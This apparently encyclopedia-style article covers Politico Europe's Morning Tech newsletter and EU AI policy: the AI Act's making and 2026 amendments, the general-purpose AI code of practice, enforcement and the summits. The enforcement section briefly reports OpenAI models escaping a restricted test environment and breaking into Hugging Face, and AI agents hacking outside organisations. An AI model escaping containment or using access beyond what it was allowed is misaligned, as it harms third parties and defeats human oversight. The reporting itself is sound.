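# Morning Tech, Politico Europe's daily newsletter on EU technology policy

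## The newsletter, its writers and its subscribers

Morning Tech is a weekday morning newsletter on European Union technology policy. Politico Europe, the Brussels-based edition of the American political news company Politico, writes it for subscribers to Politico Pro, a paid service for people who follow policy for work. Politico's American newsroom has a separate newsletter, also called Morning Tech, about technology policy in Washington.

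Morning Tech is part of the Pro bundle. According to an undated trial offer at the University of Helsinki, each user gets one morning newsletter per policy area, short news alerts, longer articles, access to the archive, and Brussels Influence, a weekly newsletter on lobbying. The offer listed seven policy areas, including technology, health care and energy.

Most issues are paywalled, so non-subscribers learn what is in them largely from Politico's own promotion. In spring 2025 Pieter Haeck, a senior technology reporter at Politico, posted on Bluesky about a story that was "Exclusive, in Morning Tech". It reported that 62 members of the European Parliament had signed questions to the European Commission, the EU's executive, about Hungary's possible use of facial recognition to identify people at Pride events. Politico had already run a free article reporting that the EU was looking into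 whether the Hungarian plan was illegal. The newsletter gave subscribers a follow-up that matters mostly to people who work on the subject.

Another issue, from May 2025, recapped the first day of Politico's AI & Tech Summit in Brussels. On the second morning, Politico (2025) sent followers to "PRO Morning Tech" for the full recap. When the summit closed, it promised more analysis in the next day's newsletters and offered one-week free trials. Two issues are a small sample, but they suggest a mix of small scoops and summaries of what the technology crowd in Brussels did the day before. Haeck also linked to a leaked draft of the Commission's startup strategy and, one Friday night, to its plan for simpler record-keeping under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. Those links led to Pro's website, and the posts don't show whether the same stories ran in the newsletter.

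Readers could mistake other Politico newsletters for Morning Tech. Brussels Playbook is free and covers EU politics as a whole. Anyone can sign up and get it at 7am every weekday, according to Politico's description of itself in the German Marshall Fund's *Digital Media Partnership*. It began in April 2015. *EurActiv's The Brief, POLITICO's Playbook and the impending Brussels bubble e-mail newsletter*, a blog post from the public affairs firm FleishmanHillard, attributes its quick success to people in Brussels having far more sources than they can read, a problem that a good newsletter solves. *Digital Bridge*, now discontinued, was a weekly about technology politics on both sides of the Atlantic, written by Mark Scott, then Politico's chief technology correspondent. Its tagline was "for global technology elites and political influencers". Politico promotes Cyber Insights, a specialist title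 on cybersecurity and data protection, alongside Morning Tech.

### Origins and ownership

Politico and the German publisher Axel Springer formed a joint venture in September 2014 to bring Politico to Europe. That December the venture bought European Voice, a newspaper on EU affairs once owned by the Economist Group, and a French conference business. It relaunched the paper under the Politico name in April 2015 and introduced Politico Pro that September. In August 2021 Axel Springer agreed to buy all of Politico, including the other half of the European venture, for about $1 billion.

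Morning Tech is probably about as old as Pro, though its start date doesn't seem to be on any of Politico's pages. The earliest trace of it is in a hiring notice, *Politico hires Kayali to cover tech in Europe*, where Roush (2018) mentioned that the reporter Laura Kayali had worked for Politico in Brussels from September to December 2015 and had contributed to Morning Tech, "Politico's daily technology-related newsletter for PRO subscribers". Pro had only just opened at that time, so the newsletter was very likely one of its first products. It still had the same name in May 2025.

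### The writers

Many reporters on Politico's technology desk have no documented role in Morning Tech, but three people do. One of them, Laura Kayali, contributed to the newsletter in 2015, then spent two and a half years at Contexte, a policy news service, before returning to Politico in November 2018. Kayali now covers defence from Paris after eight years on technology policy, according to the Warsaw Security Forum's *Laura Kayali*.

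Clothilde Goujard was lead writer of "the daily European tech newsletter", almost certainly Morning Tech, according to Talking Biz News' *Politico taps tech reporter Goujard to cover privacy*, an undated notice of Goujard's move to the privacy beat and to Cyber Insights. The third writer is Pieter Haeck, who leads Morning Tech according to *Pieter Haeck*, an undated profile on The Org, a directory of company staff. Haeck joined Politico in May 2021 from the Belgian business daily De Tijd.

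It is less certain who leads Morning Tech in late 2026. HumanX's *Pieter Haeck*, a speaker biography for a conference in Amsterdam in September 2026, lists Haeck as a senior technology reporter on artificial intelligence, advanced chips, quantum technology and their geopolitics, and doesn't mention a newsletter. Jasper Bennink, who covers technology policy across Berlin and Brussels, writes for the "POLITICO Technology & AI newsletter", according to WeAreDevelopers' *Jasper Bennink*, another speaker biography from 2026. That could be Morning Tech under a new name, a loose description of it, or a separate product for Germany.

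The rest of the desk matters to the newsletter's readers anyway, since a Pro subscription includes its articles and alerts. Several of its reporters have worked on AI:

- Gian Volpicelli came from the magazine Wired and was Politico's main name on the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, during the last stretch of negotiations. *What's actually happening with Europe's big AI law* (2023), an interview in one of Politico's American newsletters, introduced Volpicelli as someone who had followed the bill since 2021. Volpicelli left for Bloomberg in August 2024, as Roush (2024), in *Bloomberg hires Volpicelli to cover Europe tech*, reported.
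- Mathieu Pollet covers telecoms, satellites, cloud computing and media. The posts of Pollet (2025) include a June story, written with Haeck, that the Commission was open to delaying some of its AI rules.
- Eliza Gkritsi reports on technology policy from Brussels with a focus on platforms, according to the Delphi Economic Forum's *Eliza Gkritsi*.

Cybersecurity has had its own editor since March 2022, when Politico promoted Laurens Cerulus (Ahmed, 2022, *Cerulus appointed cybersecurity editor at Politico Europe*). Cerulus was also deputy technology editor that year. Sam Clark joined the cybersecurity beat in September 2024 from MLex, a regulatory news service (Roush, 2024, *Politico hires Clark to cover cybersecurity in Europe*). Jacob Parry came from The Capitol Forum, which reports on competition policy, to cover competition, technology and industrial policy (Roush, 2025, *Politico hires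 Parry to cover EU competition*). Most of these moves are between a few specialist outlets that seek the same documents from the same officials.

### What a subscription costs and who buys it

The best public figures on subscriptions and revenue date from April 2018, when Digiday's *Half of Politico Europe's revenues come from paid subscriptions* put the starting price of Pro at €7,000 a year. Large customers paid sums in the low six figures, depending on how many people needed access and how many policy areas they took. Subscriptions brought in just under half of Politico Europe's revenue, up from 30 percent in 2016, and the rest came from advertising and events. Total revenue was growing 30 percent a year, and the company expected to break even in 2019.

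There seem to be no newer public prices. On its sales page in June 2022, Politico listed none and invited readers to get in touch, but claimed more than 1,000 organisations as customers. A figure of 45,000 subscribers, also from 2018, covers all of Pro's paid products together. There is no public circulation figure for Morning Tech alone.

In 2018, Digiday described a large proportion of Pro's subscribers as lobbyists, trade organisation employees and government affairs staff (people who represent a company to public authorities). EU institutions also pay for Pro. These readers have a professional reason to want news early, and Politico openly appeals to it. Its undated sales copy, *You won't know unless you go Pro*, offers news "before your competitors even get wind" of it.

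The same copy lists many services other than journalism. Subscribers can use a database to track a bill, its amendments and the people working on it. They also get contact details for "policy influencers", invitations to drinks with policymakers, and access to a members' club. A separate research division writes reports to order. So the price of Pro is a poor guide to what anyone would pay for the newsletter alone. In 2018 Nirvi Shah, then editor of Pro in Europe, told Digiday that the goal was to be "totally indispensable", and that Pro had moved into data and research because of the number of rivals in each policy area.

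Some Pro stories later become free to read, so what subscribers pay for in those cases is earlier access. In spring 2025, Haeck posted a Pro story about the Commission banning AI agents from its online meetings, then posted it again with a link to the public site and the note "Now free to read for those still without PRO subscription".

### How an EU law is made, and what a draft is worth

The value of a head start depends on how the EU makes laws. With few exceptions, only the European Commission can propose a law. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the 27 national governments meet, can then rewrite the proposal, and both must adopt the same text before it becomes law. Approval in the Council usually requires the votes of at least 15 countries that together have at least 65 percent of the EU's population, so one large government changing its mind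 can determine whether a clause survives.

The AI Act went through all the stages of EU lawmaking, starting with the Commission's proposal in April 2021. Parliament and the Council then each worked out a position. In Parliament, one or two members called rapporteurs lead on a bill and negotiate amendments with "shadow" rapporteurs from the other political groups. The rise of generative AI forced lawmakers to update the bill. Meyer (2023) reported in *Europe's A.I. Act enters the final stretch* that Parliament approved its preferred version on 14 June 2023.

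The next stage was the trilogue, the closed negotiation in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle a common text. For the AI Act, it took almost six months and ended in the small hours of 9 December 2023, according to Gibson Dunn's *The EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act* (2023). Staff go through the text line by line at what Brussels calls the technical level, and politicians negotiate whatever remains in dispute. Some discussions involve very few people. When the technical talks dragged in October 2023, Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two rapporteurs, tried to speed them up by inviting the shadow rapporteurs to dinner without their assistants, according to Table.Media's *AI-Act* (2023). Trilogue talks can also end without a deal, as they did in spring 2026 after hours of negotiation over delaying parts of the AI Act, according to a report by Haeck summarised in the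 Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*.

A deal reached in trilogue is provisional. Lawyers then clean up the text, Parliament votes on it in full session, and ministers adopt it in the Council. The law enters into force 20 days after publication in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, but its duties may start much later. Bird & Bird's *Technical efforts underway to push AI Act across the finish line*, a law firm's note from early 2024, gave the AI Act's original timetable: six months for the bans, twelve for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, 24 for most of the rest and 36 for some high-risk systems.

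The official record is thin for much of this period and missing at some of the most important moments. After the December 2023 deal, for example, there was no consolidated text of the AI Act. The law firm Bird & Bird, whose clients wanted to know what the law would require of them, compiled its guide, *Key insights from the political agreement on the AI Act*, from various reports and told readers to treat it with caution because the sources were so mixed. Meanwhile, Volpicelli was telling Pro subscribers how continuing changes to the text could affect facial recognition and generative models, according to *What's actually happening with Europe's big AI law*.

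Draft legislation is most useful to readers while it can still be changed. In February 2026 the Council was working on amendments to the AI Act, and *Dispatch from Brussels* (2026), a briefing from the trade association techUK, went through the first draft. The draft fixed the delayed dates for high-risk systems at December 2027 and August 2028 by removing the Commission's power to start the duties sooner. It also restored a registration duty that the Commission had wanted to drop, and moved some enforcement powers from the Commission's AI Office to national authorities. A company that sells a high-risk system could use the dates to plan its budget. If it opposed the registration duty, it could lobby national ministries before they settled their position, whereas once the clause was published in the Official Journal it could only comply.

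Politico is not the only news service that obtains such papers. In March 2026, when Parliament's negotiators on the same amendments were close to a common position, its Brussels rival Agence Europe had already obtained their latest compromise, dated 11 March, and described it in *MEPs finalise their negotiations on report revising AI Act*.

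## Reporting on the AI Act, from the 2021 proposal to the 2026 amendments

The AI Act mostly regulates AI according to what people use it for. It bans a short list of uses, such as social scoring (rating people on their behaviour). It permits "high-risk" systems but puts strict duties on the companies that make and use them. A system can be high-risk because of its use, for example in hiring, education or border control, or because it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a lift or a medical device. Companies that make general-purpose AI models have separate duties however the models are used, and extra duties for the most powerful models. Under the original timetable, set out in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), the bans started on 2 February 2025, the duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2025 and most of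 the rest on 2 August 2026.

Politico covered the making of the AI Act on its free website and on Pro. It is mostly unknown how much of that coverage also ran in Morning Tech.

### The 2021 proposal and the 2023 deal

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI only in settings that the Commission considered risky, such as schools, workplaces and critical infrastructure. It had no good way to regulate a model like the one behind ChatGPT, which didn't exist yet, because such a model can do almost anything and isn't tied to one setting. Volpicelli explained this problem in the Politico interview *What's actually happening with Europe's big AI law* on 12 December 2023. Little of Politico's coverage from 2021 is easy to find now, so its record on the law is easier to judge from late 2023, when the final negotiations were under way.

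By then two disputes were holding up a deal. Parliament wanted a complete ban on facial recognition, while national governments wanted their police to keep it. Parliament also wanted rules for what people then called foundation models, but France, Germany and Italy thought such rules would hamper innovation. Volpicelli attributed Parliament's position partly to the June 2024 elections, because members couldn't tell voters that the bill left out ChatGPT.

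The best-documented reporting from that November is by Politico's rivals. The argument over foundation models nearly sank the bill that month. Parliament's negotiators reportedly left a meeting early after two governments asked to withdraw the planned rules. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member, would have put the chance of a deal at that point at no more than 10 percent, according to *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, a report by IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that asked for codes of conduct instead, with no sanctions at first. Euractiv (2023), a Brussels news outlet, saw the paper and reported on it the next day. Another technical meeting on 27 November made no progress, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions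 to break deadlock*.

The last session took nearly 40 hours, according to The Economist's *Europe, a laggard in AI, seizes the lead in its regulation*, and ended early on 9 December. The negotiators kept binding duties for general-purpose models and put the heaviest ones on models with "systemic risk", a new label that replaced "foundation model". Volpicelli listed the criteria under discussion for that label: computing power, the number of fields a model can work in, the number of business users and skill at particular tasks. The final law's criteria include computing power and the number of business users.

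On 11 December, Volpicelli warned Pro subscribers that later drafting could still change the rules on facial recognition and generative models. In an interview the next day, Volpicelli said that the Spanish government, which chaired the talks for the Council, considered about 99 percent of the text settled. The view in Paris was that the fight wasn't over, and the complaints came from as high up as President Emmanuel Macron. Volpicelli also admitted that reporters couldn't see what the technical meetings were adding. One participant, Parliament's co-rapporteur Tudorache, did describe the negotiations on the record on Politico's podcast, in *Inside the EU’s tense AI negotiations*.

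The warning was right about facial recognition. The December deal had restricted its retrospective use, on footage that already exists. La Quadrature du Net's *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance* says the technical talks then "gutted" the restriction, although Spanish negotiators had promised that nothing of substance would change. La Quadrature is a French digital rights group that wanted a much wider ban, so "gutted" is a partisan word, but the claim about timing is specific and matches what Volpicelli had told subscribers to watch.

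The duties on generative models were still at risk after the deal. A week later, Germany, France, Italy and Poland told the other governments that they wouldn't sign off before they had a final text, and France's digital minister was calling the agreement merely a "step", according to Axios' *EU isn't done with its AI Act yet* (2023). The duties survived and took effect in August 2025.

Like Volpicelli, Luca Bertuzzi, then Euractiv's AI reporter, noticed that the text was still open. He predicted at least four more weeks of technical work in an interview with Tech Policy Press, *Europe Advances its AI Act*, which also went through the deal in detail. Pro subscribers got a short list of the clauses most likely to change, which is more useful than a general caution to a company with a stake in one of them.

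### The leaked drafts of November 2025

Two years later the Commission decided to amend the Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital laws. According to Nolan (2025), in *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump*, the Financial Times first reported the AI part, based on a draft and an interview with an unnamed senior EU official. Under the draft, companies already using high-risk systems could get a one-year grace period, and fines for breaking the transparency rules would start only in August 2027. The official said Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration about changes. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the Commission was considering delaying parts of the Act but had made no formal decision.

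Others soon had a draft too. On 10 November the law firm CMS published a summary, *LEAKED* (2025), of a draft that gave generative AI products already on sale an extra year to add machine-readable watermarks. The same day, Table.Media reported in the headline of *Digital Omnibus* (2025) that there would be no "stop-the-clock", meaning no general postponement. But nine days later the Commission proposed one, which would delay the high-risk rules for up to 16 months, until technical standards and other support were ready, according to Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025). The leaks correctly pointed to a delay but were wrong about its size, so a compliance manager who relied on the draft would have had the wrong date for the high-risk rules, the most expensive part of the law.

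Politico's earlier reporting proved more accurate here. Haeck and Pollet wrote in June 2025 that the Commission was open to delaying some of its AI rules, and it proposed doing so five months later. Politico's *The EU promised to lead on regulating artificial intelligence* then described the EU as "hitting pause" under pressure from the United States and tech companies. The Commission said it proposed the delay because the standards weren't ready. Both explanations are probably true, because the standards were late and the Financial Times' official had already acknowledged the conversations with Washington.

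### The talks of April and May 2026

By spring 2026, Parliament and the Council agreed on the delay itself but disagreed about Annex I, the Act's list of product safety laws. For products under the laws in Section A, a high-risk AI component must meet the requirements of both the AI Act and the product law. If a law is moved to Section B, the AI Act's requirements no longer apply directly to its products, and AI in them is left to the product law. The centre-right in Parliament wanted to move a whole group of laws to Section B, and Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, had promised at the Hannover trade fair to free industrial AI from the Act's constraints. On 23 April, Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that the member states had refused and were heading for an open conflict with Parliament.

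The trilogue at the end of April failed. Haeck reported that the main dispute was over machinery and medical devices, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute. Parliament's centre-right, with German backing, wanted them regulated under their own sectoral laws, which several member states and the centre-left opposed. Politico learned from diplomats and EU officials that the talks had no new date, according to heise online's *Blockade in Brussels*. Siemens told Politico it wanted an end to "double regulation".

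Two competitors covered the same night. Bertuzzi, by then at MLex, wrote that talks broke down around 2am over the move from Section A to Section B, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. Haeck reported the same sticking point in less legal terms, and the agreement between two specialist reporters is good evidence that both were right. Euractiv's Maximilian Henning found that "German backing" was not unanimous. The day before the meeting, the Social Democrats in Germany's parliament, Merz's coalition partners, had sent their European colleagues a letter, with a title beginning "VERY URGENT!", urging them to oppose the change.

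Politico reported that the negotiators had set no date for further talks, while *Europeans Fail to Reach Agreement on AI Rules*, a GigaLaw digest of legal news, reported that talks would resume the following month. The negotiators met again on 6 May. Both reports may have been accurate at 2am, but the lack of a date did not mean that the talks had collapsed.

The high-risk duties were still due on 2 August, so if the amendments failed or came too late, companies would have to comply with rules for which the standards didn't exist yet. Agence Europe's *AI omnibus, European Commission confident of agreement* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had said on the record on 5 May that a solution was likely the next day. On 6 May Haeck (2026), in *Germany set to secure win for industry in AI talks*, named the probable winner. The deal came early the next morning after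 nine hours of talks, and it took machinery out of the AI Act's direct scope.

The headline was right, but industry won less than it had demanded. Arba Kokalari, the centre-right member who led for Parliament, had wanted to move 12 laws out of Section A but secured the move for only one, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*. Medical devices, also a sticking point in April, stayed in Section A. The Commission can waive particular AI Act requirements for medical devices, toys, lifts and boats where the sectoral law already has similar ones. Kokalari also denied that the machinery exemption was a concession to Germany alone, saying that companies across Europe had complained.

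The institutions' own statements were the best source on the contents of the deal, and they were free, but a careful reader needed more than one. The Council of the EU's press release, *AI*, mentions the restored registration duty, which covers systems that companies themselves consider exempt from high-risk status. Parliament's press release leaves that out but includes a narrower definition of "safety component", which the Council's release omits. Under that definition, AI that only assists a user or improves performance no longer counts automatically as high-risk, provided that its failure wouldn't endanger anyone. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) is shorter and mostly gives the new dates. None of the three mentions the failed meeting in April or what each side had wanted.

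Agence Europe added details from the negotiations, including Kokalari's tally and the wording of a recital (an explanatory paragraph in a law) on the new ban on AI-made sexual images. An unnamed European source also gave it deadlines that were missing from the press releases. The Commission has until August 2027 to settle where the AI Act overlaps with other product laws, and until August 2028 to write AI safeguards into the machinery rules. Those dates would be useful to a manufacturer's lawyer. But the same article gets the watermarking deadline wrong, giving it as "2 December next year" in one paragraph and 2 August 2026 in the next. The correct date, in both institutions' releases, is 2 December 2026.

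Politico's contribution was its coverage of the politics. In April it reported which camps were fighting and over which products, and on 6 May Haeck reported who was about to prevail. Politico then called the deal the "first significant rollback" of EU digital rules, in a report quoted in The Week's *Why the EU is rolling back AI restrictions*, and described it against a background of American pressure and industry complaints. Kokalari answered that kind of description by saying that the EU was "not weakening any safety rules". A subscriber who read only Politico's reports would have understood the deal well but still needed the official documents to comply with it.

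In late April, a company could use the news of the breakdown to decide whether to prepare for 2 August after all. By 6 May, it had a few hours left to lobby. Some professional readers found the running coverage more of a burden than a help. The law firm Bristows wrote in its *AI Act Omnibus* that the drama had made it hard to tell real developments from "Brussels noise", and treated the 7 May announcement as the first news that mattered.

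### Adoption and what followed

The European Parliament reports that it approved the provisional deal in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Ministers adopted it on 29 June. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates its publication as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 to 24 July. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) dates its entry into force to 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The Council of the EU's statement on the final vote, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the same main dates as the May deal.

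| Rule | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Watermarks from generative AI already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI-made sexual images of real people without consent, and of child abuse | None | 2 December 2026 |

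Whether "rollback" was the right word depends on the product. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels has mainly gained time. Raposo thinks the Act is too demanding on high-risk systems and would have preferred a deeper cut. If Raposo is right that the changes are mostly cosmetic, "pause", the word Politico used in November, fits better. It does fit better for most high-risk systems, because nearly all the duties are still in the law, with later dates.

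Safeguards for machinery that uses AI, by contrast, now depend on an act that the Commission has until August 2028 to adopt. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026) give the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, with no record to show why. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards before the Commission adopts that act, but Ståhl and Romani point out that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

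## Reporting on the code of practice and the AI summits

The AI Act applies to every company that sells AI in the EU, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice applies only to companies that sign it, and the declarations that governments issue at AI summits are political promises with no legal force. Much of the news about the code and the declarations is therefore about who will sign them.

### What signatories of the code agree to do

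The code sets out how companies that make general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all of these companies. The third, on safety and security, applies only to the few whose models are advanced enough to carry "systemic risk".

Under the transparency chapter, a company fills in a standard form for each model, with details such as how it trained the model and how much energy that took. It gives part of this information to businesses that build products on the model, and the rest to the AI Office on request. The copyright chapter is mostly about collecting training data from the web. A signatory promises to respect paywalls, avoid known piracy sites and obey the instructions that website owners leave for crawlers. It must also give authors and publishers a contact point for complaints.

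The safety and security chapter is much more demanding. A company must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, then test each model against that standard before release. It must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, loss of human control over the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a risk is too high, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. It must also protect the model from theft, send the AI Office a report on the model, and tell the office about serious incidents.

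Some of these promises are hard to interpret. Commitment 8, for example, covers who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of that commitment, came out 15 months after the code. It divides the responsibility into four parts: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who own it, and providing assurance that the arrangement works. The company also has to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A commitment that needs its own report leaves a lot open about what a company that signs it will do.

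In return, signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, which the Commission says means less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving it some other way. The Commission also said in its invitation to companies, *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), that it would focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the code. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in the MLex report *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that refuses to sign has the same legal duties, but has to work out its own way of showing that it meets them.

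### Three drafts and a missed deadline

Independent experts chosen by the AI Office wrote the code, with comments from hundreds of companies, academics and campaign groups. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025.

The third draft met the most opposition in Parliament. It required companies to assess some risks but let them choose whether to consider others, including risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Later in March, a group of lawmakers who had worked on the AI Act complained to the Commission that assessments they had meant to be compulsory had become voluntary. The final text partly addresses their complaint. Companies have to look for risks to fundamental rights, but they judge for themselves whether those risks are serious enough to count as systemic. Only the four named risks count as systemic automatically.

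Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, thought industry had too much say in the code of practice. In April 2025 it and the German group LobbyControl argued that the big model developers had privileged access to the drafting, including their own workshops with the experts in charge, while civil society groups had far fewer chances to be heard. The workshops can be defended on the grounds that the developers have to carry out the code and know most about how their models work. But they also had the most to gain from weaker wording, and outsiders had little means of checking what they asked for.

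The experts were supposed to finish the code by 2 May 2025, but it came out ten weeks late, on 10 July, as Jackson (2025) noted in *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*. That left companies just over three weeks before their duties under the Act began, as Andrews noted in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a report for IAPP. Three drafts had been free to read, but they didn't show which companies would accept the final code.

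### Who signed

The code of practice had drawn little comment a day after its publication. Meta and Google wanted to study the text first, and OpenAI was still examining it, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. OpenAI soon announced in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that it intended to sign if the AI Board, on which the member states sit, approved the text unchanged.

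Meta declined to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went beyond the AI Act, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Google Signs EU AI Code of Practice While Meta Declines*. Whether the code goes beyond the Act is partly a legal question. The Act sets out duties in general terms and leaves the code to fill in the detail, so almost any specific measure could look like an addition to someone who wanted fewer measures.

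Google also had complaints but signed the code. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed Google's worries about copyright demands that exceed EU law, slow approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported that Google was signing the code in full. The same item, from 30 July, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral were also signing, Microsoft and Aleph Alpha were set to, and Meta was not.

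All those predictions were right. The Commission published its first list on 1 August with 26 companies on it, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. According to Bertuzzi, the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

One large developer, Elon Musk's xAI, signed only the safety and security chapter of the code, leaving out the other two. It has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. xAI may have objected more to the copyright chapter, which restricts what a company can collect to train its models, even though the safety and security chapter is the most burdensome.

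The Commission keeps the current list of signatories on its web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and the list has changed more than the news coverage suggests. In April 2026 it had 28 full signatories, plus xAI. By 1 August 2026, the day before enforcement began, it had 21, and it still did in early September. One name, AI Studio Delta, was new, and eight had gone: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing.

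The Commission's page gives no reason for the removals. None of the eight is a well-known developer of large models, so they may have decided, or learned from the AI Office, that the code was never meant for them. The timing suggests that the list was being tidied up before enforcement. The removals make little practical difference, because all the big companies that signed in the first weeks are still listed: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta is still missing, as are the best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

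It is hard to say what Morning Tech added, since no public source seems to credit it, or Politico Pro more broadly, with being first to report any company's decision on the code. It may well have had some of the decisions early, because its reporters talk to the same lobbyists who were advising these companies. But any lead would have been short, as OpenAI and Google announced their own decisions and the Commission's list was public on 1 August. An exclusive about Google's intentions in mid-July would have been useful to a rival that was still deciding, but not two weeks later.

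### What the Commission has done with its new powers

For the first year, the Commission couldn't punish anyone for ignoring the duties on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a company to fix problems and restrict access to a model in the EU. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The team that evaluates models was small for the job. It had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

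It faced a difficult case before it started. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who had led the Act through Parliament with Tudorache, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to be more active, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

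The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers before the regulator, describes the supervisors as very cooperative until then. In the requests, each titled "Simple request for information", the AI Office assumed that companies had already checked whether their models fell under the rules, prepared the documents, and either signed the code or found another way to comply with its three chapters. So although the code is voluntary, the AI Office measures every company against it, which is close to what Meta had objected to.

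Euractiv first reported the story two days later, in an interview with Henna Virkkunen that it published in French as *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Virkkunen wouldn't name the companies but said the Commission had required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after its release. The Commission also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies, including some that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal requests. A company that keeps refusing to answer can be fined for the refusal itself.

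MLex reported the news the same afternoon. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients across the United States, Europe and Asia. Euractiv's report was more useful to a company that had just received a letter or feared getting one, because it distinguished the security questions from the copyright ones and explained why some companies got no security questions. Virkkunen said the Commission had already been in close contact with some developers for months.

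In October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) by Bertuzzi, now at Euronews. It isn't clear that the Act covers these hacks, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release, and at least the Hugging Face break-in began in a test. Lawyers disagree about how far the law reaches, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

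Both companies have signed the code, including the chapter on safety and security, which covers loss of control and risks that arise before release. The Commission may therefore find it easier to ask whether they kept their commitments than to argue about the limits of the Act. But a voluntary code can't give the Commission powers that the law doesn't. If the exemption for testing applies, it isn't clear what the Commission could do about a broken commitment.

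Politico's best-documented reporting here covers the politics of enforcement. Haeck and Anne McElvoy reported for Pro that Axel Voss, a German centre-right lawmaker and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, thought enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" it should be. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, summarised the story. Voss had made the remarks publicly, on one of Politico's own podcasts, but they were still worth reporting because complaints that the Commission is too soft usually come from the left and from campaigners. When they come from the president's own party, the AI Office is more likely to get more staff or tougher instructions.

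Some governments want to go further, and Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, agrees that access is necessary but doesn't think it is enough, because the companies still decide what counts as "safe" and when they have tested enough. Martino Lena wants a public classification of those decisions so that outsiders can at least see and compare them. The code has the same weakness, because it makes companies set a limit on risk and stick to it but mostly lets them choose the limit.

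### Paris, February 2025

The AI summits began in Britain in November 2023 and continued in Seoul in May 2024. In Seoul, Britain, the United States, 25 other countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement accepting that advanced AI could pose "severe risks", for instance by helping non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons. China was not on the UK government's published list of signatories.

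France hosted the next summit, the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025, with a different focus. The closing declaration was about making AI "inclusive" and "sustainable". The signatories said they wanted to widen access to AI, keep it safe and trustworthy, help innovation and avoid a market dominated by a few companies, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. They also wanted to know more about how AI would affect jobs. The declaration contained little about catastrophic risks and did not require governments to do anything by a particular date.

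The EU and around 60 countries, including China and Germany, signed. The United States and Britain did not, as MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025) reported.

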